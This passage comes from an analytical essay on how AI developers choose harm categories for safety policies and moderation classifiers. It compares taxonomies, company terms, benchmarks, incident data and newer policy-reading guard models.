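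Matching categories to ethical theories doesn't solve this problem if every category passes. Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, sorted 66 types of harm into eleven categories. They then rated how directly each of eleven theories, from utilitarianism to existentialist ethics, would condemn each category, and found strong agreement on nine categories and moderate agreement on two. But their significance test compares the average rating with zero, and they gave no category a neutral rating under any theory, so every category was certain to pass. A more useful test would have included doubtful candidates, such as profanity, to see whether any failed.

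### Too general for a classroom

A well-founded taxonomy can still give little help to the people who use it. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) calls the DeepMind and Shelby taxonomies invaluable for mapping harms but too broad for assessing a particular use. For example, false information may be a high risk when someone asks a chatbot about politics but a low risk when someone is writing fiction.

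Kennedy and Vargas Campos (2024) develop this criticism for schools in *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety*. They borrow "vernacularization" from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who studied how communities adapt human rights to their own circumstances. In vernacularization, a school's teachers and students rework a general list themselves instead of having experts translate it for them.

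Kennedy and Vargas Campos use misinformation as their worked example. The general definition covers false or misleading information that gives people inaccurate beliefs. They rename the category "accuracy, authenticity and treatment harms" and extend it to reasoning that a field has rejected, even if it looks correct. They also identify consequences that a general list would miss. Students build up a "learning debt" when they have not encountered reliable material, and teachers may take the blame for an AI system's mistakes.

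The example is better evidence that misinformation is especially serious in schools than that schools need different categories. A classifier would still have to find mostly the same false answers, though a school might want a lower threshold or a different response. Kennedy and Vargas Campos did not test whether their version helps a school catch more problems. They concede that the process is costly and that communities with bad experiences of research may refuse to take part. Even so, their criticism weakens the claim that companies can derive a finished list from a general account of harm, because such an account doesn't determine how much each harm matters in a given place.

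### Reasons that the safety labels did not record

Annotators also bring their own ideas of harm to a task. In *Just a Strange Pic*, presented at the 2025 AAAI/ACM conference on AI, Ethics and Society (AIES), Wang, Díaz and colleagues examined the optional comments that annotators wrote to explain their ratings of AI-generated images. The study used 1,000 pairs of prompts and images, with prompts that people had written to draw out unsafe pictures. The 637 annotators came from 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity, and each judged about 50 pairs. They rated how harmful each image was to themselves and to others, from 0 to 4, and marked whether it was biased, sexual or violent.

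The annotators left 5,372 comments, on 16.8% of the ratings. Fear was the emotion they mentioned most often, 233 times. Nearly half of these mentions concerned violent images, but the next largest group concerned images that annotators had not marked as harmful. Some annotators found distorted faces disturbing, although the instructions did not mention image quality. Others judged the prompt as well as the picture, and wrote that a racist request had produced a harmless image.

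Wang and colleagues looked for moral reasoning by having OpenAI's GPT-4o search for six kinds of moral concern, including care, equality and purity. It found at least one in 24.4% of comments, 7.0% of prompts and none in the instructions. These percentages are unreliable because GPT-4o did poorly on text that trained people had already labelled, with F1 scores (on a scale from 0 to 1) ranging from 0.24 for purity to 0.54 for care. A third of the annotators also never commented, while 90 commented more than 20 times each. The comments themselves, more than the percentages, suggest that the three labels left out much of what the annotators were thinking.

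But annotators seem to have rated some images as harmful partly because they found them offensive, which is not harm in Feinberg's sense. Comments that expressed concerns about purity, which is closely tied to disgust, went with higher harm ratings, as did comments about care and equality. A company that wanted a principled category would have to separate these reasons, and adding a comment box would be only a first step.

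Annotators also disagreed about whom they were protecting. On average, they rated images as more harmful to others than to themselves, though the task did not specify who the "others" were. The gap was larger for White annotators (0.34 points) than for Black annotators (0.14). One image came from a prompt that used a racial slur against Black people. Every Black annotator called the image safe, and every other annotator called it unsafe.

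*What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) argues that centralised moderation assumes one boundary of harm can apply to everyone. That assumption is more reasonable for credible threats than for gory pictures. A credible threat endangers its target no matter who else reads it, so one rule can cover everyone. Whether a gory picture is distressing depends on the viewer, so a personal setting would serve most people better.

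### Whether principle and practice can share the work

On a moderate version of the view, developers decide on principle which harms matter, then settle the boundaries of each category through practical work. Anthropic's process roughly fits this, since staff think about kinds of harm when they write the policy and engineers then build classifiers to detect violations. So does the work at MLCommons, which chose its hazards by legality and risk and then refined the definitions by writing prompts. Some adjustment is unavoidable. Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022) write in *Characteristics of Harmful Text* that turning foresight about harms into rigorous benchmarks is not straightforward.

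This version explains the self-harm and biological weapons categories well. In both cases, the companies seem to have started from the seriousness of the harm and then worked out what they could detect or test. It is less convincing where a practical decision changed what the category was about, as when MLCommons made its rule on elections depend on disclaimers.

Anthropic's framework includes feasibility of mitigation among its factors, so its staff may also weigh what they can do about a harm while they are still deciding how much it matters. That is sensible for a company with limited resources, but it makes the two judgments hard for outsiders to tell apart.

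The principles are also too broad. Anthropic's five dimensions cover most of what people care about, so almost any category would fit one of them after the fact. Hive's filter for phone numbers could count as economic protection, and Civitai's ban on pictures of hypnosis could count as protecting autonomy. Anthropic's ban on cruelty to Claude is a rare exception, since it doesn't fit easily under any dimension if it is meant to protect the model rather than people. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic's New AI Harm Framework Invites Risk Nuance to Today's Models* reports that Anthropic expects to add dimensions as they become relevant.

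### What a company would have to publish

To show that it had derived a category from principle, a company would need to publish its reasoning from before it trained the classifier. For harassment, it would state which interests it meant to protect, how a generated message could damage them, and which merely offensive messages it meant to leave alone. It would then record each later change to the definition and the reason for it. For example, if the company limited the category to explicit insults because annotators could not judge whether a message was part of a campaign, readers could see what the category no longer covered.

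Research on fairness offers a model. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, follow much the same steps from concept to measurement as Wallach and colleagues, but concentrate on the explicit definition. They define fairness with a principle from political philosophy. Let *d* stand for the factors that may justify treating people differently, *s* and *s′* for two groups whose difference should not matter, and *F* for the distribution of benefits and harms. A system is fair if

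*F*(· | *s*, *d*) = *F*(· | *s′*, *d*)

If a chatbot gives career advice, *d* might be qualifications and *s* gender, so equally qualified men and women should have the same chance of good advice. People can still dispute whether qualifications are the right basis, but the basis is explicit.

A principled company would also count the harm its filters cause. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a taxonomy built from social media comments, includes wrongly blocked creative writing and wrongful account bans among AI harms. Someone who loses an account to a false alarm is worse off than they would otherwise have been, and the company has arguably wronged them too. The company's published reasoning should therefore explain why a category prevents enough harm to justify these mistakes.

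MLCommons has come closest to this standard among the groups whose lists appear here. It published its criteria and named the hazards it could not yet test, though it barely explained why. OpenAI's 2022 paper has detailed definitions but no argument for putting those five categories, rather than others, at the top.

The most convincing evidence for this view would include a decision that a company made on principle, against its commercial interest. Building the self-harm classifier may be one example, since OpenAI could have saved money by leaving it out. Another would be dropping a category that was easy to detect and popular with customers because the content harmed nobody. OpenAI, Meta and Google have not given that reason for any change to their lists since 2020.

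## Where the lists differ between companies and what they leave out

Companies seldom explain their harm categories, but comparing their lists helps to show why they chose them. Developers of language models use broadly similar technology, so their lists should mostly agree if detectability determined the categories. If customers and laws did, the lists should differ by country and type of business. Comparing the lists with harms people have suffered also shows which ones nearly every company leaves out.

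### Twenty-four policies in one scheme

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) is the largest comparison of this kind. It covers 16 policies from nine developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Baidu, and eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and mainland China. The researchers read every line, noted each risk that a policy named, and merged entries that described the same risk in different words. They did this without language models to avoid invented entries.

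"AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)" groups 314 specific risks into 45 categories, then 16, then four. The total depends partly on how the risks were counted, because 60 of them come from combining three discriminatory activities with 20 protected characteristics, and another 72 from combining privacy violations with types of data. The 45 categories are a better basis for comparison.

Four of the 45 categories appeared in every company's policies: harassment, privacy violations, types of sensitive data, and other unlawful activity. Detectability should restrict policies less than it restricts classifiers, because a policy rule takes only a few words to write. This may explain why every company named harassment even though OpenAI and Meta both found it hard to detect. AIR 2024 divides harassment into eleven parts, such as threats, trolling and doxing, and no company named more than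 six, so the companies agreed less than the shared name suggests.

Some differences follow national borders. Only DeepSeek and Baidu had rules on offensive language, disrupting social order, unfair market practices and fraudulent schemes. The detectability view can't easily explain the difference on offensive language, since simple software has been able to find swear words for decades and the other developers still had no rule against it. Chinese law explains the rule on social order much better. Each company's policies covered more than 90% of the categories in China's Interim Measures on generative AI.

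Companies don't always add a category when a law covers a harm. Unfair market practices appeared in the rules of all three jurisdictions, yet no Western developer listed them. A 2023 American executive order warned against using AI to undermine workers' rights or increase surveillance of them, but no company had a matching rule. The order mostly gave instructions to federal agencies, and the EU's AI Act had not yet taken effect, whereas the Chinese measures already bound providers. Companies may respond only to laws that someone can enforce against them. President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025.

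Other differences depend on the product. Stability AI, which makes image generators, was the only developer with a rule on non-consensual nudity. DeepSeek's terms for its online service covered nearly all of the 17 categories of harmful content, but its licence for a downloadable model covered five in detail. Meta did the opposite, with more detailed rules for its Llama models than for its own AI service. Neither detectability nor a company's home country can explain why it would publish two such different lists.

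The researchers left out the policies of Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba because they were too general to add new risks. This is reasonable for building a taxonomy, but it makes developers' policies look more thorough than they are on average.

### Policies from 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the whole exercise on newer policies. The closest attempt, *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026), compared the terms of five companies in November 2025 using 15 broad categories. All five companies prohibited illegal activity, violence and hate, harm to children, and abuse of the platform. Anthropic's terms covered all 15 categories, OpenAI's covered 13, Google's ten, DeepSeek's eight, and xAI's seven. But the researchers took their categories from Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms, starting with Anthropic's, so those two companies were likely to score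 well.

Four of the five companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI) are American, so national law can't explain why their lists differed. Of these four, only Anthropic and OpenAI had rules on designing weapons, and only Anthropic and Google had a rule against sexually explicit content. Detectability can't explain the differences either, since sexual content is among the easiest categories to detect.

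A single gap in such a table is weak evidence, though. AIR 2024 found privacy rules in every company's policies, including Google's, but Davidson and colleagues found none in Google's. Google may have changed its rules, or the two teams may have read similar wording differently.

The influence of foreign law is clearer in OpenAI's terms. They prohibit inferring people's emotions at work or in education, "except when necessary for medical or safety reasons", and predicting crimes solely from someone's traits or profile. The EU AI Act bans both practices and has almost the same exception for emotions. A company would be unlikely to arrive at that combination from its own experience with chatbots.

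Licences for downloadable models show signs of copying. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) compares the restrictions on five models. All five cover harm, breaches of law and deception, but only DeepSeek and the image generator Stable Diffusion specifically restrict automated decisions and discrimination. These two also share restrictions on personal data and exploitation. DeepSeek is a Chinese language model and Stable Diffusion is a Western image model, so neither law nor product explains the match well. A common template might explain it, because Stable Diffusion uses a standard licence written for reuse. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (2025) suggests that developers have come to agree on which restrictions such licences need.

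### Three sets of labels

Training labels test detectability more strictly than policies do, because each label needs examples that people can recognise. The table compares three sets of labels. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA for training guard models, *ShieldGemma* (2024) is Google's family of guard models, and *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is a dataset from Peking University.

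| Subject | AEGIS2.0 | ShieldGemma | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of categories | 12 core, 9 finer | 6 | 14 |
| Self-harm | Own category | Under dangerous content | Own category |
| Harassment | Own category | Own category | No separate category |
| Profanity | Own category | Own category | Offensive language, with hate speech |
| Weapons and drugs | Two categories | Weapons under dangerous content | One shared category |
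| Privacy | Own category | None | Own category |
| Discrimination | No separate category | Promoting it counts as hate speech | Own category |
| Politics | With misinformation and conspiracy theories | None | With controversial topics |
| Animal abuse | None | Under violence | Own category |
| High-risk government decisions | Own category | None | None |

All three lists cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm in some form. We would expect this agreement if companies chose categories that are easy to detect, but also if they took categories from earlier lists. NVIDIA's team chose its core categories by looking for overlap with lists from OpenAI, Perspective, Llama Guard and MLCommons, partly to simplify evaluation. When companies build their lists from one another's, agreement between them is weak evidence about what is easy to detect.

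NVIDIA also had a way to find harms missing from the earlier lists. Annotators could mark a conversation "Other", then choose from further candidates or describe the hazard in their own words. The team turned these answers into nine finer categories, including "High Risk Gov. Decision Making". Annotators can apparently recognise a conversation about such a decision, though they couldn't tell from it whether the decision was fair.

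Google trained ShieldGemma on all six of its categories but reported results for only four: hate, harassment, sexual content and dangerous content. Its test set had 40 examples of obscenity and 70 of violence, compared with at least 239 for each of the others, because the team had generated examples for only those four. The same four were the settings Google gave developers when it launched Gemini, so Google probably chose which categories to measure based on an existing product.

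The best evidence that detectability shapes the categories is how the lists change when classifiers move from text to images. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) presents an image version that covers sexual content, dangerous content, and violence and gore, but drops hate and harassment. OpenAI's classifier also scores images for violence but not for hate or harassment. Gore is visible in a picture, while an insult often depends on the caption or on who receives it, so Google and OpenAI could both have chosen their image categories based on what a model can detect. Meta, however, kept all of Llama Guard's categories when it extended the model to images.

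### What the benchmarks missed

Many benchmarks take their categories from company policies, so they can leave out the same harms. In *AIR-BENCH 2024*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues compared three leading safety benchmarks with the 45 mid-level categories of AIR 2024. SALAD-Bench covered 32 of them (71%), HEx-PHI 23 and HarmBench 12. Twenty-one categories appeared in no more than one benchmark.

All three left out non-consensual nudity, automated decision-making, discrimination against protected groups, unfair market practices and attempts to deter people from voting. SALAD-Bench combined eight existing datasets and still left these out, which suggests that the datasets had much the same omissions. HEx-PHI drew on OpenAI's and Meta's policies, neither of which had a rule on non-consensual nudity.

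Zeng and colleagues counted whether a benchmark addressed a category at all, not how well it tested the category, and they measured coverage against a taxonomy that several of them had helped build. They then made their own benchmark from all 314 risks, so the 71% describes the benchmarks of early 2024, not a current limit.

A later benchmark, *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), went further into particular industries. It is unrelated to PolyGuard, the guard model that Alibaba tested on political prompts. The researchers extracted over 1,000 rules from more than 150 policies in eight fields, including finance, law, education and human resources. They had language models write examples that broke each rule, and then wrote harmless counterparts on the same topics. They ran 19 guard models on more than 100,000 examples.

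The table gives recall for four of these models on seven sets of rules. The GDPR is the EU's data protection law, and MD-Judge 2 is an openly available guard model.

| Rules tested | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 4 | OpenAI's current classifier | MD-Judge 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cybersecurity | 86.2% | 75.9% | 46.9% | 90.1% |
| Finance | 82.8% | 60.6% | 9.1% | 62.8% |
| Social media messaging | 36.3% | 54.8% | 14.7% | 72.4% |
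| Writing code | 36.0% | 29.0% | 0.1% | 45.0% |
| Human resources, service companies | 38.6% | 23.7% | 6.0% | 70.9% |
| EU AI Act | 53.4% | 3.8% | 8.9% | 71.5% |
| GDPR | 60.2% | 3.4% | 10.5% | 84.9% |

Llama Guard 4 caught about three quarters of the cybersecurity violations and about one in thirty of the GDPR violations. Meta's list has had a privacy category since Llama Guard 2, so having a category doesn't guarantee that a model will catch much of what a law counts as a violation. Llama Guard 4 also did far worse on the GDPR than the older model, although both models' lists included the category.

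Adding categories can still improve detection. OpenAI's older text-only classifier caught 0.4% of the cybersecurity violations, while the current one, which added labels for wrongdoing, caught 46.9%. OpenAI also replaced the underlying model, so the new labels may account for only part of the improvement.

MD-Judge 2 can detect privacy violations in a test, but a company that ran it on ordinary traffic would block a great many harmless messages. Its F1 score on the GDPR examples was 81.7, which implies a precision of about 79%. Since about half the examples were harmless, it must have wrongly flagged roughly 23% of the harmless ones. The result does not refute the detectability view, because detecting a harm in a test is much easier than detecting it with an acceptable number of false positives.

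Not all the low scores reflect poor detection, either. OpenAI didn't design its classifier to enforce the GDPR, and Meta didn't design Llama Guard to enforce Chinese political rules. The examples also came from language models rather than real users. Still, performance varied even among the rules for a single platform. For Instagram, the guard models' average F1 score was 0.715 out of 1 for hate speech and 0.273 for misrepresenting one's identity.

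### What goes wrong in practice

Two studies from 2025 compared expectations about AI with recorded harm. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, examined about 460,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and most of those sections contained only the site's default template. The researchers extracted 37,401 mentions of risks from the rest and compared them with 967 risks from academic and industry frameworks and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on news reports.

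| Type of harm | Developers' mentions | Risks in researchers' frameworks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of autonomy | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about discrimination and toxicity (44% of mentions) and technical failures (37%). These made up 27% and 24% of incidents, so developers were worrying about real problems. They wrote much less about fraud and manipulation, perhaps because they can measure a model's errors more easily than they can predict how scammers will use it.

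These percentages count copied text every time it appears, so one popular paragraph about bias can count as much as hundreds of original ones. Most people who upload models to Hugging Face also don't run a moderation service. Fraud is a more common concern among companies that do run one than in the model cards. Four of the five companies in Davidson's comparison had a rule against it.

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examined reports of 499 incidents involving generative AI and recorded what went wrong and who was harmed. Malicious use contributed to 198 of them, many involving deepfakes that impersonated executives, attributed false statements to politicians or placed people in pornography. Most of the 499 incidents harmed people who had not used the system, whereas an earlier study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI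 found that most harmed the user.

Failed safety features contributed to only 13 of the 499 incidents. Longer category lists might not have prevented many of the others. For example, when Li and colleagues could identify the tool behind a pornographic deepfake, it was built on an openly available model such as Stable Diffusion. People can run such models on their own computers, where no company's classifier checks the request.

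The two incident databases that Li and colleagues used define an incident as a single event, so they seldom include harms that build up gradually. News outlets favour sensational cases, and companies have little reason to publicise problems they find themselves. The 4% for social, economic and environmental harm is therefore a poor guide to how much of it AI causes. Classifiers that read one message at a time will tend to miss gradual harms too.

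### Harms that no single message contains

Discrimination is the clearest example. Suppose an employer uses a chatbot to screen job applicants, and it recommends 30% of the men and 24% of equally qualified women. Every rejection may be polite and plausible. The unfairness lies in the difference between the two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and an auditor with *n* applicants from each group can test whether chance might explain it:

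z = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √([*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *n*)

Statisticians usually treat a z value above 1.96 as unlikely to be due to chance. With 50 applicants of each sex, z is only about 0.7, but the same gap would pass the threshold with roughly 420 of each. The auditor also needs to know each applicant's sex and qualifications, which may not be in the messages. If they are not, a better text classifier would not help.

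Other harms become visible only over time. Someone who has a chatbot draft their difficult emails for years may lose the ability to write them, although asking for one draft does no harm. Li and colleagues list weaker critical thinking, addiction and isolation among the harms that probably accumulate in users and rarely reach a database. To find these harms, a company would have to track the same users for months, which raises privacy problems.

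In other cases the person harmed is not part of the conversation. An image of a woman in underwear may be an advertisement she posed for or a fake made from her holiday photograph. The two pictures can be identical, and the difference is whether she consented. A company can reduce the risk by refusing to generate undressed images of any real person, but this also blocks images of people who have consented.

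Li and colleagues added one such harm that they had not found in earlier taxonomies, "overburdening ecosystems". For example, several magazines received so many poor AI-written stories that they closed their online submissions. A classifier would have flagged none of the stories, but the number of them harmed the editors and the human writers who lost a place to send their work.

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, note that nobody has settled whether a harm that one model spreads across many people counts as one incident or thousands. They also warn that AI providers may be unable to detect diffuse harms, and would then depend on reports from those affected. But a rejected applicant, for example, has no way of knowing that the chatbot treated other people better, and so may not report it.

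### Whether someone else covers them

A company might reply that it hasn't overlooked these harms but deals with them elsewhere. It could say that moderation classifiers are only meant to check messages, that fairness researchers can test for bias before release, and that discrimination law already applies to employers.

This reply is strongest for automated decisions. In November 2025 every company in Davidson's comparison except DeepSeek had special requirements for high-stakes uses. Anthropic, for example, required human oversight and disclosure in areas such as employment, housing and insurance. An employer knows who applied and whom it hired, while the company behind the model may see only part of this, so it makes sense to give the main duty to whoever holds the records.

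The reply is weaker for sexual images of adults made without their consent. Davidson and colleagues found no specific term against these in the rules of xAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek. Within weeks, users were asking Grok to undress women in photographs. By early January 2026 they had produced at least 20,000 such images, including some of children, and the European Commission had called the images illegal. Davidson and colleagues write that users, rather than xAI's own checks, appear to have raised the alarm. There was a law against the images, but it had not led xAI to stop them. Detection problems alone also don't easily explain the missing term, since a company that sells image generation can write a rule against undressing strangers in photographs before it has a classifier to enforce it.

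Companies could provide the evidence to decide between the two readings. If another team handles discrimination, the company should be able to publish that team's tests and results. It should also be able to say how often it has acted against customers who ignored the rules on high-stakes decisions, because a clause in the terms of service doesn't show that anyone checks compliance. If detection is the obstacle, the lists should start to include these categories once companies can easily analyse thousands of conversations together. Easier analysis should make little difference to the lists if other teams already cover the harms.

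Mandatory incident reports could provide outside evidence, depending on how each law defines an incident. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU AI Act counts a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights as a "serious incident", which could include discriminatory hiring. California's law on frontier AI mainly covers catastrophic risks, stolen models and loss of control, so it would normally exclude the same hiring system. The reply about other teams would look much stronger if European reports revealed many cases of discrimination that providers had already found and corrected, but it would look like an excuse if the cases came mostly from rejected applicants and their lawyers.

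## Whether classifiers that read a written policy remove the limits of detection

Policy-reading classifiers are language models that check each piece of content against a written rule included in their input. They could let a company add a harm category with little more than a written description, which would make it hard to blame detection for gaps in the company's list. If these classifiers work well enough, detectability shaped the lists mainly because of the technology of the time, and companies can now choose categories by starting with the harm rather than with what they can detect.

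### From trained labels to written rules

An older classifier has one output for each category, which engineers fix during training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that such a classifier is never given the policy. It learns what unsafe content has in common from thousands of examples that people labelled under the policy. If the company changes the policy, people have to label examples again and engineers must retrain the classifier.

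With a policy-reading classifier, the company only edits the text. Suppose a health forum has this rule:

> A post breaks this rule if it encourages readers to go without food for more than 24 hours.

A member invites others to join a parish's two-day fast before Easter. The post encourages a fast of more than 24 hours, so the classifier should flag it. The moderators never meant to forbid religious fasts, so they add "unless the fast is part of a religious observance" to the rule. Given the longer rule, the classifier should now allow the same post. An older classifier with a label for disordered eating would give the post the same score before and after the edit.

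*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests whether a model follows the written policy by keeping an image the same and changing the policy so that the correct answer flips. A model that relies on its own general idea of harm will get one answer in each pair wrong.

*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) points out that Meta's original Llama Guard already took its list of categories as text. Newer classifiers that read a written policy differ mainly in their training, which prepares them to apply rules written by other people.

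### What the developers' own tests found

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 as a free download in two sizes. It is based on Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements on policy-labelling tasks. The model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, so a developer can see how it seems to have interpreted the policy.

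OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which a model judged each text under several policies at once and got credit for a text only if every verdict was correct. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b succeeded on 46.3% of texts, Safety Reasoner on 52.2%, and the much bigger GPT-5 on 43.2%. Because one wrong verdict fails the whole text, these figures understate accuracy on individual policies. OpenAI does not state how many policies it used, but with five policies and independent errors, 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each.

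The same report says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better, and that companies may prefer them for more complex risks. A written rule is therefore most useful for a category that is new or has few examples.

Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, tried to make a small model follow the written policy instead of its own idea of harm. David Willner, who co-led the project, had rewritten Facebook's early rules so that strangers could apply them. The team gave the model the same posts under different policies that led to opposite correct answers. One policy on hate might forbid subtle slights against many groups, while another might forbid only violent threats against a few. A model that had learned a single idea of hate would fail under one of the policies.

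Zentropi, the company behind CoPE, released a successor in May 2026. Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B* compares the new model with 17 other models and settings, using posts and policies that were not in the new model's training data. The table gives F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for four of the models. Llama Guard 4 is the only one of the four that its developer trained on a fixed list.

| Subject | CoPE-B | gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller model | GPT-5.4 | Llama Guard 4 |
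|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Self-harm | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Hate speech | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Sexual content | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Toxic speech | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Drugs | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Violence | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Harassment | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| Average | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.52 |

Zentropi wrote the policies, labelled the posts and built the winning model, so there is reason for some caution about the ranking. Llama Guard was also tested on definitions that Meta never intended it to apply. On a public hate speech dataset labelled by other researchers, Chakrabarti and colleagues found almost no gap, with the first CoPE scoring 84%, Llama Guard 3 83% and ShieldGemma 82%. Reading the policy may help mostly when the policy differs from the usual definition.

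Harassment is still hard to detect. None of the 18 entries in Zentropi's comparison scored above 0.75 on harassment or below 0.75 on self-harm. OpenAI held back its harassment label in 2022, and four years of better models have not closed the gap between the two categories. Chakrabarti and colleagues saw the same weakness in the first CoPE but could not tell whether it came from inconsistent data or from the subject itself.

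### Rules unlike those in training

Zentropi tested its model on new policies, but had trained it on the same subjects. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar rules. It took 1,000 conversations in ten fields, such as privacy and fraud, and had three policies for each. The first policy had about 16 separate rules. The second added exceptions and conditions, so that one rule could cancel or tighten another. The third had a similar structure but used invented concepts, which a model could understand only from the definitions in the policy.

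The table shows how often a model found exactly the right set of broken rules. In the last two rows, the model judged one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already gathered for it.

| Model and method | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger model, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
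| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger model, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

Splitting the policy into separate rules restored gpt-oss-safeguard's accuracy on exceptions and conditions, so the model could apply many of the rules individually but could not combine them. Splitting takes much more computation, because a policy with 30 rules then needs 30 judgements for each conversation. It hardly helped GPT-5.5 with invented concepts.

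An exact match is a demanding standard because the average conversation broke about six rules. Language models wrote the conversations and decided the correct answers, although experts agreed with more than 90% of the labels they checked. No company writes its policy in made-up vocabulary, so the last column overstates the difficulty of an ordinary new rule. The models tested were from mid-2026, and later ones may do better.

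Zhang and colleagues found that models often made errors by matching a keyword without checking who had said it or whether the speaker was denying it. GPT-5.5, for example, could mistake a claim the chatbot had only reported for one the chatbot endorsed. A written policy can make an exception for quotation, as OpenAI's harmless levels did for its annotators, but a model may not apply that exception correctly.

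Two other papers support the view that written policies improve detection but don't remove its limits. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that training a small guard model on written policies raised its score from 64.78 to 70.26 on a test with similar policies, but only slightly on two other tests. In *SafePro* (2026), which covers unsafe requests to AI agents doing professional work, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard detected unsafe requests with 50.5% accuracy when given a policy written for the task. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, which uses a fixed list of harm categories, scored 10.9%.

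### Medicine, finance and law

Written policies have an obvious use in specialised fields, because general lists seldom cover such fields. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a test of 2,275 prompts and answers about finance, medicine and law. One example is a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" when valuing assets. A haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the answer could help someone mislead investors.

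OpenAI's moderation classifier had an F1 score of 0.5 out of 100 on the prompts, and Perspective had 0.3. These scores are probably due more to missing categories than to poor detection, since a question about haircuts contains no hate, sex or violence. Llama Guard 3, whose categories include non-violent crimes and specialised advice, scored 71.1. ExpGuard, the researchers' own model, scored 93.3.

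ExpGuard labels content safe or unsafe without reading a policy. The main comparison also leaves out gpt-oss-safeguard and CoPE, so it can't show whether a well-written policy paragraph would work as well as specialist training data. When Choi and colleagues removed the specialist examples from training, ExpGuard's score fell to 85.3, still slightly above the best rival. Most of its ability came from general examples, and the specialist ones cut the remaining errors by roughly half.

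A policy could define "haircut" in a sentence, but someone who knows finance would have to write that sentence and check the classifier's verdicts. Even this project had the resources for expert checks only on the financial part of its test, and the experts were team members who worked in banking. Some of the labels also depend on a choice of policy. The researchers class a question about risk-free profits from betting with several bookmakers as harmful, though they note that the practice isn't always illegal and that many betting sites forbid it. A company with a policy-reading classifier would at least have to put its choice in writing.

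### The case that categories can now follow principle

Chakrabarti and colleagues make the strongest version of this case. They argue that the new models turn a machine-learning task into a writing task, which many more people can do. A safety team can try several definitions and compare the results, and two communities can enforce different rules with the same software. Companies still face hard questions about what to allow, but they can no longer use technical limits as an excuse to avoid them.

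ROOST, an organisation that supports open safety tools, likewise favours models that let each platform decide what counts as harmful instead of using someone else's list. Small platforms would benefit most, because they could never afford thousands of labelled examples for each category.

However, CoPE's training method depends on narrow rules. The team accepted only policies that independent readers could apply with very high agreement, an F1 score of at least 0.9. In practice, it had a language model reword each policy and used an AI tool to label the same posts under both versions. People reviewed the posts whose labels differed, and the team revised the policy until the two sets of labels nearly matched. The team also excluded criteria that required judging a writer's intentions or whether a claim was true.

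Chakrabarti and colleagues suggest that this limit may be valuable because it makes people state their criteria. That is a fair defence of clear rules, as is the argument that users deserve consistent treatment. But harassment often depends on intention and defamation on truth, so the method works better for categories that were already easier to label.

A classifier also can't detect some harms from the policy and the content alone. Zentropi warns that its model can't judge misinformation unless the policy or the content supplies the facts. A company could add official voting dates to its policy, which would solve part of the problem that led Meta to leave elections out of Llama Guard 2. Someone would have to keep the dates current, though. Discrimination across thousands of job applications is harder still to detect, because no single message reveals it, whatever the policy says.

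### What a new category still costs

A company needs labelled examples to check a classifier even if it needs none to train one. Zentropi tells users to tune their policies against a "golden" set of labelled examples, and to do so again when they move from the first CoPE to the second, because the best wording may have changed. Suppose a classifier's true recall is about 90% and the company wants to estimate it to within five percentage points. It needs about

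1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138

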